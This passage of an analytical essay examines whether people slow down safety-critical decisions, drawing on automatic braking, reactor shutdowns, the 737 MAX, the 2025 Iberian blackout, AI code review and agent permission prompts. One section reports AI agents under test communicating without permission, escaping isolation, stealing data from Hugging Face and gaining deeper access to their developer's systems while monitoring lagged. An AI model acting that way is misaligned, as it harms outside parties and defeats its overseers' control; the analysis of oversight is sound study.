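The formula assumes that someone needs to make a decision, but a machine left switched on can also act when nothing is wrong. If a safety system faces one real emergency in 10,000 hours but triggers falsely once in 1,000 hours, it produces ten false alarms for each emergency. It is worth having only if a false alarm does less than a tenth of the harm that the system prevents in a real emergency. Tests that consist entirely of emergencies cannot measure the rate of false alarms, even if the system makes few errors in them.

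Machines that run the same software may also make mistakes at the same time. Ten thousand drivers with a 5% error rate make about 500 mistakes, scattered over different roads and days. Ten thousand identical cars might make 500 mistakes in one afternoon, after a faulty update or an unusual pattern of glare. The expected number is the same, but a hospital that can treat two crash victims an hour can't treat 200 in that time. The average loss per decision understates the danger when many failures at once do more harm than the same failures spread out.

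Responsibility is harder to include in the sum. In Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett Calls for Team Autonomy to Safeguard Global Airspace*, Pritchett points out that under US aviation rules a pilot can delegate authority to automation and take it back, but can't delegate responsibility for the flight. So the pilot is responsible for an action that the machine may have completed before anyone could object. One could add an amount for this to *mL*, but it would be hard to say how much. It might be better to make the manufacturer responsible than to keep the pilot in a decision where they can't help.

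Automation can also make people worse at the tasks it leaves them. *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines* (Inagaki, 2005) lists complacency, excessive trust and losing track of the situation among the problems. A supervisor who has watched a machine perform well for months may take longer to notice a problem than someone who was doing the job by hand. *F* and *h* may therefore both differ from the values engineers measured before automating.

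### Machines that act first

Automatic emergency braking comes closest to the example of the driver and the lorry. A car with this system uses radar, cameras or both to track the vehicle ahead and calculates how soon the two would collide at their current speeds. It usually warns the driver first. If the driver does nothing or brakes too gently, the car applies the brakes itself.

In *Effectiveness of forward collision warning and autonomous emergency braking systems in reducing front-to-rear crash rates* (2017), Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by American insurers, compared police-reported crashes in 22 US states for cars with and without these systems. Cars that only warned the driver ran into the vehicle in front 27% less often than cars with neither system. For cars that also braked automatically, the reduction was 50%. The difference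 is a rough measure of how much automatic braking adds to a warning, although the cars and their owners may have differed in other ways.

Automatic emergency brakes sometimes come on for no reason. In 2022 the US road safety regulator opened an investigation after hundreds of Honda owners complained of this. A car that stops suddenly on a clear motorway may cause the kind of crash the system is meant to prevent. Even so, most false alarms only frighten the driver, while a real emergency usually ends in a collision unless the car brakes in time.

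Fighter pilots sometimes fly into the ground because they are concentrating on a target or have blacked out in a hard turn. The US Air Force began fitting F-16s with an automatic ground collision avoidance system in 2014. A computer continually works out the path the plane would take if it started to pull up now, and compares this path with a stored map of the terrain. When the path is about to come too close to the ground, the system rolls the plane upright, pulls up hard and returns control to the pilot.

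The system's designers made it wait until an alert pilot would already have pulled up, because pilots fly low on purpose and would have switched off a system that kept interfering. If it does activate, that suggests the pilot isn't going to act. For an unconscious pilot *F* is zero, and the comparison reduces to whether *mL* is less than *D*. By mid-2019, Lockheed Martin, which builds the F-16, had credited the system with saving eight pilots in seven incidents. The Royal Australian Air Force describes an emergency in civil flying in which an autonomous system safely landed a plane after its cabin pressurisation failed.

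Nuclear reactors have long shut themselves down automatically. In a typical pressurised water reactor, four sets of instruments measure conditions such as temperature, pressure and the rate of fission. If readings from two of the four pass a limit, breakers cut the current to the magnets that hold up the control rods. The rods drop into the core within a few seconds and stop the chain reaction. A power cut also releases the rods, which leaves the reactor in the safer state. An unnecessary shutdown costs the owner perhaps a day or two of electricity sales.

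Duplicate equipment doesn't always protect against a shared fault. At the Salem plant in New Jersey on 25 February 1983, instruments sent a shutdown signal, but both breakers stuck. An operator shut the reactor down by hand about 30 seconds later, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The operator was far slower than the automatic system should have been, but still fast enough to be a useful backup.

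A shutdown is also only one of the decisions in an emergency. At Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in March 2011, all three operating reactors shut down automatically within seconds when the earthquake struck. Their fuel kept giving off heat, as it does after any shutdown. The tsunami arrived less than an hour later and knocked out the power for cooling, and three cores melted over the following days. People had to make different decisions over those hours and days, in the dark and with most of their instruments not working.

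Protection relays on electricity grids deal with faults such as a tree touching a high-voltage line. A relay measures the current and voltage, and if they pass a set limit, it opens a circuit breaker, often within about a tenth of a second. A person would barely have noticed the fault by then. T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* (2026) reports that when the Spanish and Portuguese grids fell out of step with the rest of Europe in April 2025, protective devices kept the problem from spreading further into the continent.

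All of these machines compare a measurement with a limit that engineers chose in calm conditions, and then take one prepared action. Without that action, the outcome is terrible and arrives within seconds. A false alarm usually does much less harm, and people take over again after the machine has acted. Missile defence in space may share most of these features, but acting on a false alarm would do far more harm in nuclear retaliation.

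### The 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX had a fast automatic system whose safety depended on a person correcting its mistakes. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. Boeing added it because the plane's new engines tended to push the nose up in some conditions, not because pilots were too slow. Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would respond quickly if the system made a mistake. Two of the planes crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

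Boeing rated the hazard of MCAS activating by mistake as "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic", because it assumed pilots would recognise the problem and correct it at once. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates air accidents, describes how Boeing tested this in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). Boeing put pilots in a simulator and moved the stabiliser, the horizontal surface on the tail, as MCAS would. But it didn't simulate the sensor fault that might cause this movement, so the pilots didn't get the other alarms the fault would also set off.

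The published figures show how far the assumption was from what happened:

| Response to an unwanted MCAS activation | Time |
|---|---|
| Boeing's assumption: recognise it, then react | 1 second + 3 seconds |
| Boeing test pilot in a simulator, 2012 | More than 10 seconds |
| Lion Air crew on the day before the first crash | 3 minutes 40 seconds |
| Lion Air crew that crashed | Never identified the cause |

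ThePrint gives the assumed times and those of the Lion Air crews. The simulator result comes from a congressional report, and CBS News adds that the test pilot called the condition "catastrophic". Boeing recorded the finding in six internal reports over several years but did not tell its customers or the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft. Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* says the four-second assumption followed accepted FAA standards.

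The pilots' physical reactions weren't the main problem. On the Lion Air flight that crashed, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes, and the crew countered nearly every push with a switch on the control column. On the Ethiopian flight, the captain began to respond about three seconds after the first push ended. MCAS pushed again five seconds after each correction if the sensor still showed a steep angle. To stop it for good, the pilots had to recognise what was happening and cut power to the stabiliser motor.

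The pilots had to work this out while the control column shook and the instruments disagreed about speed and altitude. The NTSB concluded that Boeing hadn't adequately considered how several simultaneous alarms would affect the pilots' response. Crews also didn't know the system existed, according to the Indonesian investigation reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019). Simple reaction time is a poor guide to a task like this. The Lion Air crew that landed safely found the right switches, but took 55 times as long as Boeing had assumed.

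After the first crash, the FAA told airlines what to do if MCAS misfired and let the plane keep flying. AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019) reports that the agency assumed 99 out of 100 crews would react successfully within 10 seconds. The agency also projected as many as 15 more fatal accidents over the model's lifetime if Boeing left the fault uncorrected. Even with an *F* of 0.99, one crew in a hundred fails, and that failure may kill everyone on board.

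Limits on the machine would have helped more than faster pilots. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) compares the airliner's MCAS with an earlier version on a military refuelling plane. The military version used at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation and had less power to push the nose down. Pilots could switch it off by pulling back on the stick. The airliner's version relied on one sensor, and in 2016 Boeing raised its maximum stabiliser movement from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Each of the military plane's limits lowers *m* or *L*, or makes the person's correction easier.

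### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, machines cut off the power stations that Spain and Portugal needed, and people were too slow to stop the collapse. More than 50 million people lost electricity, some for up to 16 hours. An expert panel set up by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, published its final report in March 2026. The panel found no single cause, but the main problem was that Spain couldn't control the voltage on its grid.

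Voltage depends on reactive power, energy that moves back and forth in an alternating-current circuit without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage. Transmission lines absorb it when heavily loaded and produce it when lightly loaded, so voltage tends to be high when the grid is lightly loaded. In Spain, most wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage. When their output fell, they absorbed less and the voltage rose.

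In the half hour before the blackout, operators were trying to stop power from swinging back and forth across the grid. They damped these oscillations by reconnecting lines and reducing exports to France, but both steps also raised the voltage. They had also disconnected some shunt reactors, which are coils that absorb reactive power, because the oscillations had temporarily pulled the voltage down. By 12:32 the oscillations had stopped and voltages were within limits.

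ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing on the findings, gives the main times. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* gives the others, which it takes from the full report.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| From 12:32:00 | Large renewable plants cut output by about 500 megawatts (MW), and smaller ones lose another 208 MW. Voltage rises. |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects on overvoltage, taking 355 MW with it. |
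| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 MW. |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in several provinces disconnect, removing 928 MW. |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe. Automatic systems cut off customers to balance the grid. |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect. |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France disconnects, and the Iberian grid collapses. |

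Only 24 seconds passed between the Granada disconnection and the loss of the alternating-current lines to France. The plants behind the Granada transformer had been absorbing 165 megavars of reactive power, according to Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*. Losing them raised the voltage at other plants, whose relays then disconnected those plants too. Disconnecting at high voltage protects a plant's equipment, which makes sense for one plant on a healthy grid, but the harm from each disconnection rose steeply once others were following it.

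Some of the disconnections shouldn't have happened. The panel found overvoltage limits set lower than the rules allowed, and some plants disconnected without the delay that would have let a brief spike pass. Bialek (2026) notes in *Iberian blackout* that the early disconnections came while the transmission voltage was still below Spain's upper limit of 435 kilovolts. At Granada it was 417.9 kilovolts. Voltage inside a plant can be higher than on the line outside, so this doesn't prove that every relay was at fault. T&D World reports that at least 10 disconnections broke the requirements, but the panel couldn't establish the cause of most of them.

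Red Eléctrica (2025), which runs the Spanish grid, also called for a review of protection settings to prevent incorrect disconnections. The company has an interest in the answer, since the Spanish regulator opened a probe into it and electricity producers in April 2026. EPRI, an American research institute for the power industry, found that overvoltage protection had frequently disconnected plants and customers in Spain before.

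The systems that cut off customers worked as designed but couldn't stop the collapse. They were built for a shortage of generation, which makes the grid's frequency fall. Disconnecting customers corrects the shortage, but it also lightens the load on the lines and removes equipment that absorbs reactive power. Bialek explains that this pushed the voltage up further and caused more plants to disconnect. An error rate measured on ordinary shortages would not have predicted how the systems performed in this emergency.

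Human slowness was also part of the problem, and the speed argument is right about that. Operators in Spain switched shunt reactors by hand. At 12:32 about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected, and there was no time to connect the rest. Albustami and Taha cite the panel's finding that manual control was too slow for the final 38 seconds. Only equipment that adjusts itself continuously, including suitably controlled generators, could have limited the voltage in that time. The panel recommended automating the reactors as well as checking the relays.

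Portugal already required its renewable plants to help control voltage automatically. No plants disconnected there until 12:33:18, and Bialek says the country had no voltage problem of its own before the failure in Spain brought its grid down. Spanish renewable plants could have provided the same service, but the rules didn't require it. According to UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), Red Eléctrica had identified this gap before the blackout and was waiting for the regulator to approve new rules.

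## Is the person the cause of delay? AI agents and cyber defence

The speed argument's third premise is that the person causes the delay. This was true of the Spanish grid operators, who had to connect reactors by hand and were too slow. It is not necessarily true wherever a machine finishes its work and waits for someone to approve it. The wait may be a small part of the total time, or each approval may be quick but there may be too many of them.

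### What removing a step saves

Amdahl's law also applies to the human step. If a person's step takes up a share *s* of a process's total time, removing it leaves 1 − *s* of that time, so the process becomes at most 1/(1 − *s*) times as fast.

In an invented example, a company takes 14 days to install a security fix, including one hour for a manager to sign it off. Fourteen days is 336 hours, so removing the sign-off would save about 0.3% of the time. If the sign-off took nine hours out of ten, *s*, its share of the total time, would be 0.9, and removing it would make the process ten times as fast. The formula gives an upper limit because the sign-off may overlap with other work. Removing it would save no time if, for example, the manager reviewed the fix while engineers were still testing it.

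The sign-off's share of the total time also grows when other steps get faster. If AI did everything except the sign-off 300 times faster, the other 335 hours would shrink to 67 minutes, and the same one-hour sign-off would take up 47% of the total. The manager would become the bottleneck without being any slower than before. This is the best reason to take the third premise seriously even where people cause little delay today.

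If the manager needs five minutes to read the request and spends the rest of the hour in a meeting, the company can recover most of that hour by having a second manager on call.

### Queues

In another invented example, 60 items an hour arrive for review and each takes two minutes. One reviewer can clear 30 an hour, so the backlog grows by 30 an hour. After eight hours, 240 items are waiting, which is another full day's work. Faster reflexes would barely help, because they would save perhaps a fifth of a second on each two-minute review.

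The problem is the reviewer's throughput, but anyone waiting for a decision experiences it as latency. An item that arrives at the end of the day waits eight working hours for a two-minute review. Two reviewers would only just keep pace, and queues would still form when items arrived unevenly. The company could also send fewer items for review, or the reviewer could spend one minute on each, which would let her keep pace with new items but check each one less thoroughly.

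### Code review at a company that doubled its output

Software companies now face this problem because AI writes code faster than people can read it. A developer usually submits a change as a *pull request*, which colleagues can review before someone merges it into the main program. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes Anthropic's prediction that if people can't keep up with Claude, "human review will become the bottleneck to AI development". It also quotes an OpenAI researcher who says he barely looks at raw code any more.

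The most detailed evidence comes from one mid-sized software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told the engineers to double their output within a year by using AI, and chose merged pull requests as the measure. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the work of 802 developers there, who submitted 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. Average monthly output rose from 21.2 to 44.3 pull requests per active developer. By comparing developers before and after they started using AI with colleagues whose use hadn't changed, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied a developer's output by about 1.5. The rest of the increase reached everyone at about the same time, so the researchers couldn't tell how much of it was due to AI.

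The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times, so there were about twice as many for each reviewer. The company met the demand mostly with automated review.

| Share of pull requests receiving | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

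People did more reviewing after the surge, even though they commented on a smaller share of pull requests. For every 100 pull requests before the surge, there were about 310 after it. People commented on 39 of the original 100 and about 65 of the 310. The number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. The median reviewer commented on roughly three pull requests a month throughout, while approvals without comment roughly doubled.

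People did hold up some of this code. After adjusting for size, pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging than the same author's other pull requests in the same month. Among changes that received written comments, the slowest tenth took more than 63 hours from start to finish before the surge, more than 114 hours at the peak, and more than about 73 hours in 2026. Average waits across the company fell because more changes skipped detailed human review, not because reviewers got faster.

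The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, and bug fixes were no more common than new features in the two weeks after an AI-written change. The researchers treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, and someone who accepts the speed argument could argue from it that the missing reviews would have done little good. But these measures can't detect a flaw that nobody has found yet, or a program that has become harder to maintain. Reviewing also teaches developers how their colleagues' code works, which they may need to know when something breaks.

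### From code to finished software

Writing code is one step towards a product that people use. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how much of the gain from AI remains at the later steps, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools. The table shows developers' output after they had adopted all three generations of tools, from automatic completion to unsupervised agents, as a multiple of output without them.

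| Measure | Multiple |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved batches of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues explain the decline with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. More code can make up for a shortage of human effort only to a small extent. Their estimate of how easily one can replace the other, known as the elasticity of substitution, is 0.25, where zero would mean not at all. If the output of one stage grows by a factor *A* and human effort at the next stage stays the same, the next stage's output grows by a factor of:

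1 / ∛(θ/*A*³ + 1 − θ)

Here θ measures how strongly the next stage responds to a small increase in what it receives. Suppose θ is 0.5, so 1% more code gives about 0.5% more output. Doubling the amount of code then raises the next stage's output by 21%, and an infinite amount would raise it by only 26%. Once code is plentiful, a faster code-writing machine makes almost no difference, and further gains have to come from the stages where people work.

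This support for the third premise is weaker than it looks, because part of the conclusion is built into the model. Unless AI can do a stage entirely alone, its output counts as useless in the model until a person has reviewed it. But the company that He and colleagues studied was merging about a third of its changes without any human review. The number of releases is also an imperfect measure of delay, because a team can put three times as many improvements into each release without releasing more often.

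Customers may also cause some of the delay. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in most of the four large app marketplaces they examined, but no increase in the total use of new apps during their first three months. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to discover them. Removing reviewers wouldn't help in either case, and might make poor apps more common.

### Approval without review

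A reviewer who approves everything in two seconds causes little delay but also provides little protection. *Nominal review* is approval by a person who lacks the time or information to judge what they are approving, so the machine's choice nearly always stands.

Coding agents often ask for such approvals. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, was designed to ask its user before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to the requests. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published in August 2026. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are probably harmless and a careful person would approve them too.

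A better test is whether people block commands they should refuse. Anthropic ran one, and the developer site Hyrax reports the results. Testers blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. An automated classifier, which sorts commands into safe and dangerous, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed level. Anthropic then made the automated check the default for most customers. The company has a commercial interest in agents that run without interruption, so an outside repeat of the test would be useful, although the gap is very large.

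Fatigue explains only part of the result. Even near the start of a session, the testers let through about five in six dangerous commands, so more rest or shorter sessions wouldn't have made them reliable. They may not have been able to tell what the commands would do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that failures of user review contributed to 105. In 80 of the reports, the user had switched to approving everything automatically, often to avoid hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request didn't give the user enough information to judge it. For example, a request to run a set-up script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains.

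Surveys suggest that people approve agents' actions despite knowing the danger. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 47.7% of the software practitioners surveyed believed that they read permission requests carefully, and one participant said it was impossible to go through them all. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers who use agents, 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who had heard of incidents involving agents had nearly three times the odds of approving without close review, even after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long they had used the tools. Warning people about the risk is therefore unlikely to be enough to make them review actions closely.

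*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) analysed 11,429 reviews by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests by AI agents on GitHub. As reviewers gained experience, they approved more and scrutinised less. Some of the increase in approvals could be justified if the agents improved or the reviewers learned which ones to trust. But a reviewer who has learned to trust an agent may also miss a serious mistake by that agent.

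*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, link it to anchoring, in which people who see a machine's answer before forming their own are more likely to agree with it. They also argue that supervising automation weakens the skills it requires, because people get less practice at the task. Randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin, which Bodkin and colleagues cite, support this. Developers who used AI to learn an unfamiliar programming library were worse at understanding, reading and debugging code afterwards, and did not work much faster on average.

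Nominal review can also shield an organisation from blame without preventing harm. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control when people are responsible for preventing harm but have no real power to do so. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. By that standard, the tester who blocks 5% of dangerous commands late in a session provides some oversight, but much less than a rule requiring human approval might suggest.

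### Redoing the machine's work

A 2026 opinion essay in The Cipher Brief, a national-security news site, uses this evidence to pose a dilemma. If a reviewer independently repeats the machine's work, much of the benefit of using a machine is lost, but there is little point in having a reviewer who doesn't. A person who merely approves whatever the machine produces adds delay without adding safety. The essay describes military staff approving long lists of AI-generated targets, with Israeli officers reportedly spending as little as 20 seconds on each.

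The problem can also arise without a fast machine. The essay describes an arrangement Microsoft used to maintain US government computer systems, which ProPublica first reported in 2025. Engineers in China worked out the changes, and less skilled American "digital escorts" entered them. The escorts often didn't understand the changes, so more time would have done little good.

Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it, which weakens the dilemma. Someone who needs ten minutes to divide two long numbers by hand can check the result more quickly by multiplying. An AI may search a program for hours before it finds a security flaw, but an engineer can confirm the flaw in minutes if the AI supplies a working demonstration. For a military target, however, the evidence may consist of thousands of intercepted messages and images, and there may be no quick way to check the conclusion.

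Even a reviewer who can't verify the whole answer may catch obvious errors. The Cipher Brief's essay accepts this, and calls such catches "genuinely valuable" when an AI becomes confused in ways that a person wouldn't. It adds that these errors are becoming rarer. Whether a quick check is worth the delay depends on four things: the machine's error rate *m*, the share of errors *c* that the check catches, the loss *L* from each error and the cost of waiting. The check is worthwhile if:

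*m* × *c* × *L* > cost of the delay

Suppose that 5% of an AI's security fixes are faulty, that a quick review by a person catches 40% of the faulty ones, and that installing a faulty fix does 1,000 units of harm. The review then prevents an average of 20 units of harm per fix. If each minute of delay does 1 unit of harm, the reviewer can take up to 20 minutes before the delay outweighs the benefit. If an attack is under way and each minute of delay does 50 units of harm, even a one-minute review does more harm than it prevents.

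When an automated check is already in place, *c* should count only the errors that the check misses. Anthropic's classifier let through 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers blocked 143 commands in total, so they could have caught anywhere from none of those 116 to all of them, depending on how much their successes overlapped with the classifier's. If the successes were unrelated, adding a tester would catch about 16 more. A weak reviewer is most useful when their mistakes differ from the machine's, and the overall scores don't show whether they do.

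People also seem to pay more attention to plans than to individual requests. Hyrax reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes before it starts work, compared with 3% of its individual requests. They may reject many plans for reasons of taste rather than safety, but they are evidently reading them. Reviewing one plan also takes far less time than reviewing hundreds of commands, though the plan may not mention the command that does the damage.

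The essay recommends either making human review real, by slowing the machine or narrowing its task, or admitting that the machine decides and designing the safeguards accordingly. It doesn't conclude that people should be removed from every decision. Its case for removing them is strongest in cyber defence, where attackers can use fast machines too and many mistakes are easier to reverse than a missile strike.

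### The race to install fixes

When a company announces a flaw in its software, attackers can study the announcement and the fix to work out how to exploit the flaw. Defenders have to learn about the flaw, find which of their computers are affected, test the fix and install it before an attacker reaches one of those computers.

That deadline has become much shorter. The Cipher Brief's essay cites the Zero Day Clock, a tracker run by cybersecurity researchers, which measures the average time from the announcement of a flaw to the first observed attack using it. The average fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025, and below a week and then a day in 2026. Its projections have the average falling to an hour by the end of 2026 and a minute by 2028, but they extrapolate from a recent trend. The average also describes only the first attack anywhere in the world. Most organisations aren't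 the first victim, although a company that many attackers want to reach can't assume it will be among the last.

Whether the third premise holds for the manager's one-hour sign-off depends on how long the attackers and the company's other steps take. If attackers need a day and the company needs 14, removing the sign-off still leaves the company almost 13 days late, so it should first speed up the search for affected computers and the testing. If AI has cut the other steps to 67 minutes, the sign-off brings the total to 127. It is then the cause of the failure if attackers need 90 minutes. If they need only an hour, the company is late even without the sign-off and has to protect its computers before the fix is ready, for example by taking the affected ones offline for a few hours. That is inconvenient but easy to undo, and whoever orders it needn't understand the flaw in detail.

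Installing changes at machine speed has its own risks. CrowdStrike, an American security company, sells software that monitors computers for signs of attack, and frequently updates it to recognise new threats. On 19 July 2024 one of these updates made Windows computers crash. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review* (2024) says the company released the update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, 78 minutes later. A bug in the company's automatic checking program had let the faulty file through. Microsoft estimated that the update hit 8.5 million computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed appointments.

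Many of the computers couldn't stay running long enough to receive a corrected file, so technicians had to repair them by hand. CrowdStrike said about 97% of its Windows installations were working again by 25 July. The damage spread in little more than an hour and took about six days to repair, so the company's quick reaction helped only the computers that hadn't yet received the faulty file.

A human sign-off might not have prevented this, since a manager who saw that the file had passed its automatic check could easily have approved it. Sending the file to a small group first would have been more useful. If CrowdStrike had started with 1% of the computers that crashed, about 85,000 would have failed, and the company could have stopped before reaching the rest. The pause could have been automatic, so the case for a delay is separate from the case for involving a person. A delay would, however,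 have left the other 99% without the new protection for a while, which could be dangerous during a fast attack.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, while OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability. OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from the internet. METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models, estimates in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents communicated with one another without permission and about 700 joined the attack. METR didn't examine how OpenAI detected and responded to the incident, but OpenAI's technical report gives the times in UTC.

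| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to a test of AI agents and advise that they don't need to stop the test. |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken over an internal service, and take it offline. |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests. |
| 8 July | Agents reach the public internet. |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents first obtain confidential data from Hugging Face's servers. |
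| 11 July, 16:07 | Agents first run commands on those servers. |
| 13 July | The break-in at Hugging Face ends. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that someone has attacked it. |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to new activity inside its own systems. |
| 19 July, 17:37 | Staff begin stopping the tests. |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack on Hugging Face. |

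Noticing took far longer than reacting. More than eight days passed between the first theft of data from Hugging Face and the alert on 19 July. Staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later, so reacting took less than 3% of the total time. These figures understate the delay in noticing, because the alert concerned later activity and OpenAI did not link its agents to the attack on Hugging Face until 20 July. On 17 July, it had contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

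If an alert had arrived at 04:38 on 11 July and staff had taken the same five and a half hours to respond, they would have begun stopping the tests at about 10:12, nearly six hours before the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. People reacting at their ordinary speed could have prevented much of the break-in if they had known about it.

The response to the alert on 27 June, by contrast, failed because of staff's judgement rather than their speed. They noticed the activity, found its source and decided that the test could continue. OpenAI acknowledges that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. An automatic rule might have stopped the test that day, but it might also have stopped many harmless ones, and OpenAI doesn't give a rate of false alarms.

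The third premise does hold for part of 19 July. While staff were investigating the alert, the agents gained deeper access to OpenAI's own cloud systems. A machine that suspended the tests as soon as the alert sounded could have prevented this, and a mistaken suspension would only have delayed OpenAI's research. People would then have had time to investigate before deciding whether to restart the tests.

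## Is the person the cause of delay? Law and policy

Legislators rarely have to react within seconds, but people often complain that they are too slow to keep up with modern technology. The speed argument applies to government only if replacing legislators with a machine would make laws take effect sooner. That depends on how a state spends the years between proposing a rule and enforcing it.

### The EU AI Act

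The AI Act is the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. It bans a few uses and puts strict duties on "high-risk" ones, such as software that screens job applicants. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed it on 21 April 2021, about 14 months after publishing a discussion paper for comment. The elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of ministers from the 27 member governments, then had to agree on it. The table divides the time from the proposal to the day the main high-risk duties begin.

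| Stage | Dates | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament and Council each work out a position | April 2021 to June 2023 | 26 |
| The two bargain over a joint text | June to December 2023 | 6 |
| Lawyers and translators finish the text, both bodies vote, and the law comes into force | December 2023 to August 2024 | 8 |
| Companies and regulators prepare for the high-risk duties | August 2024 to December 2027 | 40 |

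The first two stages were slow mainly because people disagreed. Parliament's committees took until December 2021 to decide which of them would lead the work, and members then proposed more than 3,000 amendments. Late in the negotiations, France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for the large models behind chatbots, and Parliament and the governments disagreed over police use of live facial recognition. The last negotiating session took about 36 hours over three days. Parliament approved the result by 523 votes to 46 in March 2024, and the Council approved it in May.

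That session and the two votes took less than a week out of more than 2,400 days. But the bargaining before them was also part of deciding, because governments and parties used it to find out what they could accept. In that sense people did cause about 32 months of delay, though not through slow reactions or slow writing. A machine could have produced a compromise text on the first afternoon, but the 27 governments and 705 members of Parliament would still have had to decide whether to accept it.

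A language model would help more in the third stage, when lawyers check the text and translators put it into the EU's 24 official languages. If AI had cut that stage from eight months to one, the whole process would have been about 9% shorter.

Half of the total came after the law entered into force, which the law firm Cooley dates to 1 August 2024. Legislators planned much of this wait to give companies time to adapt. Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies, gives 2 August 2026 as the original start date for the high-risk duties. A later law moved it to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, the duties were postponed partly because companies needed technical standards, which translate a general duty into steps an engineer can follow. Committees of experts have to write and agree on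 these standards. The standards were running late, and a quicker vote in Parliament wouldn't have sped them up.

The postponement went through the same institutions in about eight months, compared with 39 for the original Act, so people can legislate faster than the EU usually does. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), and it came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk duties would have started. The new law was much narrower, and legislators faced a deadline. If they missed it, companies would have had to obey rules without the standards that explained them.

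The long negotiation also gave lawmakers time to learn. The 2021 proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while Parliament was still working on its position, and the final text includes duties for companies that make such models. If the EU had moved faster, it would have passed a law without those duties. It might also have amended that law quickly, so the example doesn't prove that delay was better, but companies would have had to adapt to two versions.

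### A rule about cockpit recorders

In the United States, Congress often leaves the details of a law to an agency, which issues legally binding rules. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, the agency normally has to publish a proposal, invite public comments, respond to the significant ones and explain its final choice. A White House office reviews the more important rules, and opponents can challenge a rule in court. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 16 rules for a 2009 report and found that the process took about four years on average, though some rules took much longer.

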